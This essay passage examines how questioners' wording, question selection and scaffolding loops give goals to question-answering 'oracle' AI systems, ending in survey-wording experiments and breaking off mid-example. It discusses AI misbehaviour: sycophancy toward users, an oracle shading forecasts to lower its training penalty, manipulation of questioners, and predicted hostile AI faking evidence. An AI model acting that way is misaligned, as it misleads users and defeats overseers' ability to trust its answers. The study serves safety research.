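# How the wording of questions gives goals to an AI system that only answers questions

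## What an oracle is and how its questioners' goals can enter

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. The person or program that asks a question reads the answer and decides what to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines at length whether such a system would be safe.

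Armstrong and colleagues worried that a system far more capable than people could direct the future according to goals its makers had got wrong, and getting the goals right had turned out harder than researchers expected. An oracle reduces this problem because it is meant only to answer questions, leaving people to act on the answers. They reviewed methods of keeping an oracle to that role, such as physical isolation ("boxing") and ways of checking its accuracy, and concluded cautiously that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI" but could still do harm, for instance by manipulating the people who talk to it. There is a further risk even if an oracle manipulates nobody, because whoever chooses the questions can use a capable system for their own ends.

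A chatbot without tools is the closest thing today to an oracle. The same language models also work as agents that write and run software, but when someone types a question and reads the reply, the setup is roughly the one described in 2012, without the isolation from the outside world.

### Two meanings of "goal-free"

Someone who calls an oracle goal-free may mean that the system has no preferences about how the world turns out, or that its answers serve no goal. The first can easily be true when the second is false. A street map has no preference about where anyone drives, but a burglar can use it to plan a getaway.

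A system built to have no preferences can still be used to pursue goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor, part of a design called Scientist AI, whose training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. The paper's safety argument does not cover people who use an honest predictor for harmful ends, nor does it cover agents that someone builds on top of the predictor. For tasks that need agency, the paper places the agency in a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that asks a model questions and acts on the answers. A simple scaffold might ask which of ten trades will probably earn the most, place that trade, and repeat. This loop pursues profit even though the predictor inside it has no preference about whether the trades make money.

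*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) makes the more general point that people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by its answers, so its influence on the world is the reason for having one.

Safety therefore depends on the effective objective, which is the goal that best explains the combined results of the questioner, the oracle and the use of its answers. Almost any outcome can look like somebody's goal after the fact, so identifying the effective objective requires a test. One test is to keep the same oracle and change the questioner. If the outcomes then tend toward a different goal, the original questioner was supplying the goal. If they tend toward the same goal whoever asks, that goal probably comes from the oracle. In most real cases, both will contribute.

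### Whether answering well already takes a goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that a powerful oracle must have goals of its own. Of all the ways a computer's memory could be arranged, almost none amount to a correct answer to a hard question. To find one that does, a system has to decide what information to gather, which methods to try and, on the way to superhuman ability, how to improve its own code. Yudkowsky concluded that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think". He suggested that people miss this because answering feels effortless. Someone who hears "what time is it?" and says "7:30" does not notice wanting anything, though the reply depends on a highly developed brain and a carefully made watch.

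The goal of answering questions could lead an AI system to seek more computing power, which helps with almost any hard question. In the extreme case described in *Oracle AI*, a system whose goal is to have correct beliefs might turn all the matter around it into computer hardware, killing everyone.

*Two senses of "optimizer"* (Joar Skalse, 2019) is probably the best reply, though it was not aimed only at Yudkowsky. A program for linear programming (finding, say, the cheapest delivery schedule that meets a set of constraints) searches an enormous space of possible answers for one of the very few that qualify, but it does not choose its output for what that output will do to the world. A person does push the world in some direction, and so does a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, within whatever environment it runs in. People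 use the word "optimizer" for both, and Skalse thought that parts of *Dreams of Friendliness* seemed to switch between the two meanings, or at least left it unclear which was meant. On this view, picking true beliefs out of the false ones is search, and a system's need to do that search does not show that it prefers one future to another.

A commenter named Shane had said something similar under Yudkowsky's post in 2008. Shane imagined a system that takes in data, updates a huge probability distribution and halts, like a file-compression program on an absurdly large computer. It doesn't try to obtain more data. Shane thought the dangerous part was what people would then do with it.

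Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He argued that a machine that predicts a world with computers in it must be able to model the programs on those computers, possibly including a hostile AI whose output might tempt or trick whoever reads the predictions. A commenter on Skalse's post raised a difficulty closer to current practice. A solver will not generally rewrite itself into an agent, but training can turn it into one, so that a system that only searches early in training steers the world later. Skalse distinguished the two concepts without ruling this out or taking a position on how often one kind of system becomes the other.

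The reply seems logically sound, but it doesn't establish whether a particular trained system has acquired preferences, because that depends on the training. The questioner's influence doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. People still decide what Shane's machine is for, even though it is built to have no preferences.

### Request, wording and selection

Suppose a tenant wants her landlord to replace the fifteen-year-old gas boiler in her flat, even though it works, and she consults a chatbot.

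A questioner can state her goal openly in the request by asking, "How can I get my landlord to replace the boiler?" A good answer is a plan for getting a new boiler, so an oracle that answers well serves her goal. One commenter under *Dreams of Friendliness* imagined the extreme version, in which someone asks how to take over the world and receives an answer that works. Questions differ in how much of a goal they contain, and "What would happen to my gas bill if I had a new boiler?" contains less of one than "How can I get a new boiler?"

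Her goal can also enter through the wording. Suppose she asks only about the risk. She could write "How safe is a fifteen-year-old gas boiler?" or "Isn't a fifteen-year-old gas boiler dangerous?" The second is a leading question because its wording suggests which answer she wants. She could also write "How dangerous has my boiler become?", which takes the danger for granted (linguists call this a presupposition), so any direct answer accepts it. All three questions concern the same boiler and the same risk. If the chatbot's estimate is more alarming for the leading version, her wish has influenced it, perhaps without her noticing. This is an example of steering, which means changing an answer through something other than evidence or a real change in what someone asks.

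Now suppose she words every question neutrally and every answer is accurate. She asks about carbon monoxide, how much gas old boilers waste, and a landlord's legal duties. She does not ask how often well-serviced boilers of that age fail, or what a replacement might do to her rent. Of the six answers she gets, she pastes the four that help her case into a letter. The letter argues one side using only true sentences. Her landlord could ask the same chatbot equally neutral questions and write an equally accurate refusal, in which case the same oracle would have served two opposite effective objectives.

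These routes differ in how easily an outsider can spot them. Anyone can read the request, and anyone can check for the effect of wording by rephrasing the question and comparing the answers. Selection is the hardest to spot, because no single answer is wrong and the evidence that would reveal it is in questions that nobody asked.

### A test for steering, and where it blurs

A test for steering by wording checks that a system's answers depend on what someone asks, not on how they phrase it. "How safe is the boiler?" and "Isn't the boiler dangerous?" should produce the same estimate of risk, while "How can I get the boiler replaced?" should produce a different answer. The test has to include questions that need different answers, because a chatbot that told everyone to call a gas engineer would be unaffected by wording but useless.

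Psychologists who study decisions call it description invariance when redescribing the same options in equivalent ways does not affect anyone's judgment, as it should not. *FramingQA* (2026) applies this principle to language models. It distinguishes framing, the way someone phrases a question, from the framing effect. The framing effect is the change in a model's answers that the phrasing causes when the evidence and the fact at issue stay the same.

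People rate a new treatment higher when told that 85% of patients survive at least five years than when told that 15% die within five years. Each statement follows from the other, so the test counts them as equivalent and the difference in ratings as a fault. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that such differences are often not faults, because speakers do not choose their descriptions at random and the choice can convey information. In an example from Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), labelling minced beef "75% lean" may suggest that beef is usually less lean than this, while "25% fat" may suggest that it is usually less fatty. A listener who reacts differently to the two labels may therefore be responding to real information. McKenzie and colleagues would call a framing effect irrational only if the two wordings are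 logically equivalent and also convey the same information relevant to the choice.

They argue separately that someone with no settled ranking of two options can choose differently when the descriptions change, without either choice being bad. That argument applies to questions of taste and value, but much less to questions such as how likely a boiler is to leak.

An oracle asked about a treatment with "85% survival" faces the same puzzle as the listener. The questioner may have written "survival" because the usual treatment does worse, or just because they were hoping for good news, and the oracle can't tell which from the sentence alone. The test still holds if we amend it to let wording change an answer, but only as far as the wording is itself evidence about the matter. The questioner can often remove the ambiguity by stating the survival rate under the usual treatment. The choice between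 "survive" and "die" then conveys little more, and a remaining difference between the answers looks more like an ordinary framing effect.

### How a language model learns to answer, and to agree

A large language model begins as a text predictor. Developers cut a vast body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. A training program then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. If alarmed replies usually follow questions that begin "Isn't it dangerous to..." in the training text, a good predictor will have learned that pattern.

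A plausible continuation is not yet a helpful answer, so developers tune the model on human ratings. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. From many such choices a separate preference model learns to give each answer a score $r$, usually on the assumption that

$$P(\text{rater prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so that a lead of one point means about a 73% chance of winning the comparison. The language model then goes through further training to produce answers that score highly. Truth does not appear in the formula. It counts only as far as raters recognise it and reward it. Developers also train on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code, but no program can check most of what people ask about boilers or landlords.

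A chatbot is a poor example of an oracle without preferences, partly because it is tuned on people's ratings. Bengio and colleagues point out that this tuning rewards outputs for their effect on the people judging them, which is the kind of signal they exclude from their own design.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) cites earlier work in which both humans and preference models gave higher ratings to answers that affirmed the user, so training can reward agreement even when the user is wrong. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want.

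Definitions of sycophancy vary. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the term from a 2022 observation that models repeat back a user's preferred answers to the now popular definition by Sharma and colleagues, on which a sycophantic response matches the user's beliefs instead of the truth. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires that the user give a cue, that the model move towards it, and that this move weaken the model's independent judgment or needed correction, so warmth alone does not qualify. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) likewise distinguishes substantive sycophancy, in which the model's judgment shifts, from social sycophancy, in which it need not. The substantive kind is the one that harms a questioner who wants to know whether a boiler is safe. It is also easier to measure, because an experimenter can vary the user's stated view, keep the task the same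 and see whether the answer changes to match.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether this behavior is flattery. They gave four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, multiple-choice questions in which the user endorsed a wrong option. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The wrong suggestion moved the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. Claims from apparently credible outside sources moved the models far more often than the user's own belief did, although an unsupported claim carried more weight from the user than from a neutral third party. Shapira and colleagues conclude that this kind of sycophancy is largely a failure to weigh evidence correctly, because a user's belief is weak evidence and the models give it too much weight. If they are right, the tenant who writes "I'm fairly sure this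 boiler is dangerous" gives the chatbot a little evidence along with her wish, and the chatbot may overrate that evidence even when it has nothing to gain by pleasing her.

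## Sorting questions by how much of a goal they carry

A reader needs to know what kind of question was asked to judge whether the answer serves a goal it shouldn't. A plan for getting a new boiler is the right reply when a tenant asks how to get one. If she types "How old is my boiler?" and gets the same plan, the goal came from something other than her question, perhaps the chatbot's guess about why people ask.

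In their 2012 paper on oracles, Armstrong and colleagues distinguished prediction questions ("what would happen if") from problem questions ("how can we achieve this"). They noted that people can solve problems by combining predictions, so restricting an oracle to predictions doesn't stop anyone from using it to make plans. Several kinds of question fall between asking for a bare fact and asking for a plan, and the questioner supplies something more at each step.

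### From a fact to a plan

A tenant who asks "How old is the boiler in my flat?" is asking a question of fact. She has supplied a subject and the terms for describing it, and the correct answer would be the same if her landlord asked. She may have chosen to ask about the boiler's age rather than its service record for a reason, but the answer doesn't depend on that reason.

With "Will this boiler break down before March?" she asks for a forecast, and she has added an event and a deadline. She also decides, usually without noticing, what counts as breaking down. An hour without hot water might count or might not, and the probability could double depending on which she means. (Some forecasts also change the chance of what they forecast, which is a separate difficulty.)

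The next kind of question is a forecast under a stated action, such as "What would happen to my gas bill if the landlord fitted a new boiler?" The tenant has now picked an action to consider and an outcome to watch. Her question could be read as being about bills in flats that have new boilers, or about what a new boiler would do to the bill in her own flat. The answers can differ because flats with new boilers may also have better windows. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) describes a simple correction for programs that use a predictive model. The program has the model predict the next state with no action, overwrites whatever the action would change, and has the model continue from the edited state. The tenant can do something similar in words by adding "and changed nothing else". She still hasn't said that a lower bill is good, although she has chosen to ask about the bill rather than the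 rent.

A ranking question needs a list and a standard of comparison: "Which of these two letters is more likely to persuade my landlord?" The tenant who asks this has chosen the measure that makes one answer better than the other. Rankings create a problem for anyone training an oracle to be accurate. Suppose the tenant always sends the letter with the higher forecast, and training penalises the oracle by the squared gap between its forecast for that letter and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The first letter has a 60% chance of working and the second has 10%. If the oracle forecasts honestly, she sends the first letter and the expected penalty is 0.24. If it instead gives the first letter 5% and the second 10%, she sends the second and the expected penalty falls to 0.09. Nobody discovers that the 5% forecast was wrong, because she never sends the first letter.

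*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes this failure in general terms and cites proofs that honest forecasting is reliably the best policy only if the asker sometimes chooses at random, giving every option some chance. Another remedy is to score the recommendation itself by how much the asker would value its result, using an outcome that someone can observe whether or not she follows the advice. She must then state what each outcome is worth to her, which makes the goal an explicit part of the scoring.

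"How can I get the boiler replaced?" is a full problem question. The tenant names the outcome she wants, which supplies more of a goal than any of the earlier questions did, but she lists no candidate actions and sets no limits on them. Both the actions and the limits then come from the oracle, or from the habits it learned from its training text.

### How a predictor becomes a planner

The simplest way to build a planner from predictions is to predict the outcome of every action on a list and pick the best. The planner in *Outcome-Aware Agents* has a model simulate what follows each candidate action for a fixed number of steps. It discards any candidate whose predicted course breaks a stated safety condition, then picks the remaining one with the highest predicted value for the goal. If none remain, it defers. The model answers only "what would happen if" questions, and the surrounding program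 chooses the action.

That method needs a list. A predictor can do without one if the questioner asks it to assume success and then say what was done. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{plan} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{plan}) \times P(\text{plan})}{P(\text{success})}$$

The denominator is the same for every plan, so the probability of a plan given success is proportional to how often the plan works multiplied by how common it was to begin with. Researchers call this approach planning as inference. *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference* (2017) describes a version in which the planner fixes the starting state and the goal state, then infers the actions in between. This planner starts without assuming that any action is more likely than another, whereas a language model starts with probabilities learned from a great deal of text about what people usually do.

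Suppose the tenant could do three things, with invented numbers:

| Plan | How common it is | How often it works | Probability given success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a polite email | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Send a formal letter with an engineer's report | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Break the boiler and report that it failed | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.07 |

Multiplying the second and third columns gives 0.090, 0.045 and 0.0095, which add up to 0.1445. Dividing each product by that total gives the last column. If the tenant writes "My landlord has just replaced the boiler. What did I do?", a good predictor's most common answer will be that she sent an email. The assumption that she succeeded makes the email less likely than before and the other two plans more likely, but the answers still look a lot like what people ordinarily do.

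A standard measure of how far a set of probabilities has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D = \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of plan $i$ before the question mentioned success and $q_i$ is its probability afterwards. The unit is the bit, the information in one fair coin toss. Going from two equally likely options to certainty about one of them is a shift of one bit. For the table, the three terms are about −0.33, 0.56 and 0.18, so the shift is about 0.4 bits.

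Now suppose she asks, "Which plan is most likely to succeed?" The answer is always the third plan, however common each plan is. All the probability moves to a plan that had one chance in a hundred, a shift of $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits. Both questions mention success, but if she carries out the plan she gets, her chance of a new boiler is 28% with the first question and 95% with the second, compared with 14% for a plan drawn from ordinary behaviour.

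The number of bits measures how far a plan is from ordinary behaviour, but not how harmful it is. The one-in-a-hundred plan could just as well have been harmless, such as applying for an obscure grant for new boilers.

Treating the first question as a request for advice would also be a mistake. The email is the most likely answer given success, yet it fails nine times out of ten. Assuming success means assuming good luck too, and with enough luck a weak plan works. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) found that the kinds of inference earlier researchers had used for planning are adequate only where chance plays a small part. They worked out a different kind that corresponds exactly to planning.

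There is a continuous range between the two questions. Suppose the tenant asks which plan would have worked on five similar landlords in a row. The formula now raises each success rate to the fifth power. The email drops below 0.1%, the formal letter gets 27% and breaking the boiler gets 73%, a shift of about 4.9 bits. Asking for a stronger form of success therefore brings the answer closer to pure optimisation, even if the question is still phrased as a prediction. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) treats a general version of this, in which a plan's probability depends on its expected reward. Scaling up the rewards concentrates the probability until the choice is nearly deterministic. *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (2021) describes the usual form of the method, where the probability of a policy (a rule for acting) grows exponentially with its expected reward, and the most probable policy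 is the one with the highest expected reward. With a prior as lopsided as the one in the table, the most probable policy can be a different one, as the email shows.

### Side effects that nobody mentioned

Breaking the boiler leaves the tenant without heating, costs the landlord money and might cause a gas leak. None of this appears in $P(\text{success} \mid \text{plan})$, because success means only that she gets a new boiler. A planner that maximises this probability leaves the gas leak out of its calculation entirely, rather than judging it worth the risk.

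She can give it one by changing the question to "How can I get the boiler replaced without damaging anything?" The third plan's success rate falls to zero and the other two stay the same. The formal letter is now the plan most likely to succeed, a shift of about 3.5 bits. But this protects her only from the side effect she thought of, so a plan that involves lying to a gas engineer would still pass. The safety condition in *Outcome-Aware Agents* has the same limit, because the planner discards only what breaches the condition someone wrote.

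When she only assumes success, side effects she didn't name still count a little, because the answer depends on $P(\text{plan})$. People seldom break their own boilers, partly because it is a terrible idea, so a plan to break one starts out improbable and stays fairly improbable. Asking for the most effective plan removes $P(\text{plan})$ and the ordinary caution it reflects. I think this is the main practical difference between the two questions, and it is larger than the difference in grammar suggests.

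### Choosing what to assume

In the early days of chatbots, some safety researchers hoped to get useful work out of language models by carefully choosing the assumptions in their prompts. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treated a language model as a predictor of text and a prompt as a condition, so that a person who types a prompt is asking what would probably come next in a world where that text exists. They thought questioners could steer such predictors towards quite different targets, and wanted to use this to obtain research that people might have written, without asking the model to choose actions.

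One of their demonstrations used GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that unfortunately there is no single solution. That is a fair prediction, since most articles with that title would not contain one. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the heading, making the supposed author a research group that works on the problem, the model wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. They noted that they couldn't tell whether this was the model's best attempt or merely a prediction of a document that claims success.

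More generally, a questioner can make the model assume that an observation occurred, but not that the fact behind it is true. The tenant can supply a letter saying that the boiler is safe, but the model will then consider every way such a letter might come about, including through an engineer's carelessness. For the same reason, Hubinger and colleagues warned against using a predictor directly for planning. If a program always picks the action predicted to make the most people look happy on camera, it may pick one that only affects what the cameras show.

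They also warned about assumptions that are too good to be true. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. The arithmetic is the same as for the boiler plans. Suppose one document in a thousand has an AI author, and AI authors reach a certain standard half the time, while human authors reach it once in a million attempts. A document of that standard then has about a 99.8% chance of having an AI author. A questioner who demands superb work may therefore get a prediction of what some powerful AI system would write, and that system might have goals of its own.

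Hubinger and colleagues considered several ways around this, such as assuming a world in which AI progress had stalled. They noted that these assumptions are improbable, and that past a certain point the model will assign a higher probability to a hostile AI having faked the evidence. They also considered splitting a large task into modest questions and running them in parallel. They advised against feeding one answer into the next question, because a year of research is even less likely to appear overnight than over a year. Their last resort was to "ask for less", requesting only what people could plausibly produce, which they acknowledged might look highly uncompetitive.

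Later work took up two of these difficulties. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which set out the Scientist AI design, proposes refusing questions whose premise has a very small probability, especially where harm could follow. If the premise has zero probability, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and every answer is equally valid, so a hidden goal could determine which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues address the limit to observations by labeling most training text as "someone wrote X" and treating "X is true" as a separate statement, so that a questioner can ask about the boiler and not just about letters. They concede that a model might still hold beliefs it cannot put into words, which such questions would not reveal.

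Neither proposal describes the chatbots people use now. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether prediction was the best way to understand models tuned on human ratings. A tuned chatbot usually treats a prompt as a request from a user. The arithmetic still describes what the questioner is asking for, but a chatbot may not follow it closely.

### Questions asked in a loop

A scaffold can pursue a goal even if it asks only modest questions. Suppose a program stores the sentence "The tenant wants a new boiler by December" together with a log of events. On each round it sends both to a predictor and asks, "What would a capable person in this position do next?" It carries out the answer, adds the result to the log and repeats. Each question asks only for a forecast, but the system as a whole works towards getting the tenant a new boiler.

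*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent this way, deliberately or by accident. It adds that an untuned language model can also be made into an agent by putting the goal in its input text. The Scientist AI is meant to make this harder by starting afresh with every question, so that the predictor itself remembers nothing. A scaffold gets round that by keeping the memory in its log.

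Small choices add up quickly in a loop. If the ten trades in the earlier example were equally likely to be picked beforehand, each round is a shift of about 3.3 bits. Twenty rounds total about 66 bits, enough to single out one sequence of trades among $10^{20}$. No single question looks remarkable, so anyone who checks questions one at a time could miss how strongly the whole system is optimising.

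Wang (2026) formalizes this relationship in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*. Wang starts with a program that queries a passive oracle, whose responses to a given query always come from the same probability distribution. An agentic oracle can also break a task into parts, call tools, check its results and change files, and in many deployed systems it pursues "a goal carried by the query". Both kinds look the same to the calling program, because each receives a query and returns a response.

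Wang then proves that a program with a passive oracle can reproduce the behaviour of a program with an agentic one, provided that the agentic oracle is itself built from a program and that same passive oracle, and that its full description is available. The new program contains a copy of the agentic oracle's inner program. Wherever the old program would have called the agentic oracle, the new one runs this copy and sends the resulting questions to the passive oracle. The two systems then have the same probability of taking any given course of action, and the new one uses no more tokens on average.

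Wang calls the condition strong and often unrealistic for commercial systems, which may depend on private tools and models, so the theorem doesn't show that anyone can rebuild a commercial agent from a chatbot. But it does mean that a system built on a passive oracle isn't necessarily passive. Someone assessing the system needs to see the program that asks the questions and how that program uses the answers.

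A wrong answer from a passive oracle usually only requires another query, but acting on an answer may put the goal out of reach, which Wang calls goal loss. Suppose each attempt at a step works 80% of the time, changes nothing 18% of the time and ruins the project 2% of the time. The program can retry when nothing changes, so it completes a step with probability 0.80/0.82, or about 98%. Its chance of completing twenty such steps is only about 61%. Asking more questions can raise that chance only if it reduces the risk of ruining the project.

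### Whether the predictor has the goal

One reply is that the predictor in all these examples still has no goal, and only the combined system does. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* argues for this view. An ideal predictor remains a predictor when it forecasts an agent, and by its own standard it gains nothing from scheming on that agent's behalf. The conditions in the input define the agent in the output, so changing them can make the same predictor forecast an agent with the opposite aim.

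Bengio and colleagues build their design on this separation because people can read and audit a scaffold's code. In the boiler example, someone could find and delete the sentence about December, but nobody can do that with a preference spread across billions of numbers inside a model. The scaffold can also query the predictor for the probability that a proposed action will cause specified harms, and withhold the answer when the added risk is too high.

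The reply seems right about an ideal predictor, and it matters for deciding what to fix. It is less reassuring about what the system will do, because a landlord with a broken boiler is no better off if the goal was in the program rather than the predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that asking for action plans could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking even without a reward function. Sampling highly probable plans might resemble reward maximisation, and a goal that conflicts with the safety rules might lead to a plan that exploits a loophole in them.

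The separation is also easy to lose in practice. A tenant who asks a chatbot every evening what to do next, and does it, acts as the scaffold herself. There is no code to audit. Rules on which questions people may ask would have to cover people like her as well as the programmers.

Even with an ideal predictor, the questioner's control may weaken over a long exchange. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* points out that the predictor conditions each output on the earlier ones, so the implied agent can drift. After fifty rounds, the tenant's sentence about December may be one line in a log made up mostly of the oracle's earlier answers. If the log now describes a campaign against the landlord, a good predictor will forecast the next move in that campaign, whether or not the tenant still wants it.

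## Writing the question: what survey experiments found about wording

Pollsters have measured since the 1940s how much the wording of a question changes the answers people give. Their experiments are a better guide than intuition, because some changes that look trivial moved answers by twenty percentage points or more, while some that look loaded had no effect. The experiments tested only people, so finding out whether language models react the same way requires separate tests.

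### The split-ballot experiment

In a split-ballot experiment, a pollster randomly divides a sample into two halves and gives each half a different wording of the same question. Because the split is random, the halves should hold nearly the same mix of opinions, so a difference in their answers too large to be chance must come from the wording. Frankovic explains in *Forbid Or Allow?* that an interviewer can randomise simply by flipping a coin or using the last digit of a phone number.

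The most famous example is one that Donald Rugg published in 1941. Half the sample heard "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half heard the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Seventy-five percent would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them. Each wording went to about 1,300 people, according to Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, in *Hoe makkelijk is een niet moeilijke tekst?*

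The usual check on whether chance could produce such a gap is its standard error,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two percentages written as fractions and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people. For Rugg's figures this comes to about 1.8 percentage points. Chance would produce a gap of more than 3.6 points only about one time in twenty, and Rugg's was 21.

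The gap also means that at least 21% of respondents would have taken a different side if they had heard the other question. The experiment can't identify those people or show which of the two figures is the true level of opposition.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and reported the results in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Far fewer Americans wanted to stop such speeches by then, but the two wordings still gave clearly different results. Other researchers found similar gaps in West Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. In the US General Social Survey of 1989, 19% answered yes to "Do you think the law should forbid marriages between blacks and whites?", while 32% answered no when "allow" replaced "forbid".

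In the same survey, the wording made almost no difference when the question was about a speech by an "admitted communist": 34% would forbid it and 35% would not allow it. Frankovic considers gaps of ten or more percentage points the exception in wording experiments generally.

People who don't much care about an issue seem to cause most of the forbid/allow gap. In *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, Hippler and Schwarz ran four experiments with 1,008 German adults and found that indifferent people tend to answer "no" whether they are asked if something should be forbidden or if it should be allowed. Pollsters then count the same indifference as tolerance under the "forbid" wording and as intolerance under the "allow" wording. *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010) likewise describes the general pattern as a readiness to answer "no"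 to "forbid".

Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, asked whether the choice of "forbid" or "allow" changes the attitude people call to mind or only how they turn it into one of the available answers. The evidence favoured the second. If so, a pollster who keeps to one verb can still track a trend or compare two groups, but the percentage itself means little unless the question is reported with it.

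### When a new word changes the subject

The largest well-replicated gap between wordings comes from a question about public spending. Since 1973, the General Social Survey has asked whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on a list of problems. From 1984, it also randomly assigned respondents different names for the same items (Smith, 2006). In 1985, 64.7% of 762 people said the country spent too little on "assistance to the poor", but only 19.3% of 719 people said so about "welfare".

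Smith's *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* collected comparisons from several polling organisations going back to 1968 and found an average gap of 39 points between questions about "assistance to the poor" and questions about "welfare". The gap remained in the 2014 survey, where 62% said too little was spent on assistance to the poor and 19% said the same of welfare (AP-NORC, 2020).

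One common explanation was that Americans hear "welfare" as a code word for race. Smith tested this by measuring how strongly racial attitudes were associated with answers about each kind of spending. The association was almost the same for both terms (0.23 for "welfare" and 0.24 for "the poor" in 1984, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect), so it can't account for a 39-point difference. But opponents of welfare spending tended to think their own taxes were too high, while opponents of spending on the poor were slightly less likely than others to complain about tax. Smith concluded that "welfare" brings waste and fraud to mind, though the evidence is indirect because the surveys had no questions about government waste.

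The two wordings may not ask for the same thing, in which case this isn't strictly a framing effect. "Welfare" refers to a set of programmes, not to poor people themselves. Someone can consistently want poor people to get more help and think the existing programmes waste money, so some of those 39 points probably reflect a real change in the question.

A test from June 2024 fits this reading. In *Government Welfare* (2024), YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens about either "government welfare" or "government assistance" for various groups and found no significant difference between the two wordings. Both phrases name government programmes, and the questions listed the recipients. The word "welfare" may also have lost some of its negative associations since the 1980s, although the 2014 figures suggest that it hadn't lost many by then.

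### Order, agreement and missing answers

The order of questions can change people's answers even when the wording stays the same. In 1948 the pollsters Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether their country should let in Communist newspaper reporters to send home the news as they saw it. They also asked whether a Communist country like Russia should let in American reporters on the same terms. The share who said yes to letting in Communist reporters was 37% when that question came first and 73% when it came second.

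Question order also affected support for admitting American reporters, which fell from 90% when that question came first to 66% when it came second. Once people have answered for one side, they find it hard to answer differently for the other. Schuman and Presser repeated the two questions in 1980, and support for admitting Communist reporters still rose from 55% when that question came first to 75% when it came second. When someone asks a chatbot a series of questions, the earlier questions are part of the wording of the later ones.

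Another problem is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Schuman and Presser gave one group the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and about 60% agreed. Another group got the reverse statement, that social conditions are more to blame, and about 57% agreed. A newspaper could therefore have reported a majority for either view from honestly collected data. The figures add up to 117%, so at least 17% of people would have agreed with both statements. When a third group had to choose between the two causes, 46% picked individuals and 54% picked social conditions.

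Jon Krosnick's review *Survey Research* (1999) pooled ten such comparisons. On average, 52% of people agreed with a statement but only 42% disagreed with its opposite, which suggests a bias of around ten points toward agreeing. This bias is one reason some countries test the wording of referendum questions before a vote.

Schuman and Presser also varied the answers people could choose. When they asked about an agricultural trade bill so obscure that almost nobody could have heard of it, about three people in ten gave an opinion. That fell to about one in ten when the interviewer first invited people to say if they had no opinion. On ordinary topics, offering an explicit "no opinion" option typically raised the share who chose it by twenty points or more.

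Offering a middle position, such as keeping the penalties for marijuana "about the same", also drew many people who would otherwise have picked a side, but it usually changed the balance among those who still picked one very little. Leaving it out therefore makes the public look more divided than it is, but doesn't usually change which side is ahead.

### A car crash and an epidemic

Wording can affect people's reports of what they saw as well as their opinions. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer tested this in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974). They showed 45 students film clips of traffic accidents and asked, "About how fast were the cars going when they hit each other?", replacing "hit" with another verb for some of the students. The average estimate was 31.8 miles per hour with "contacted", 34.0 with "hit" and 40.5 with "smashed".

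In a second experiment, Loftus and Palmer showed 150 students a short film of a crash. They asked fifty students the speed question worded with "smashed into", asked another fifty the same question worded with "hit", and did not ask the other fifty about speed. A week later they asked all the students whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but sixteen of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of those not asked about speed.

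The groups were small (nine students per verb in the first experiment), so the exact figures deserve little weight. The broken glass result matters more than the speed estimates because it shows that a word in one question affected the answers to a different question a week later. "Smashed" presupposes a violent crash, much as the tenant's "How dangerous has my boiler become?" presupposes danger, and the students seem to have filled in details to match.

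Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between two programmes:

- A saves 200 people for certain.
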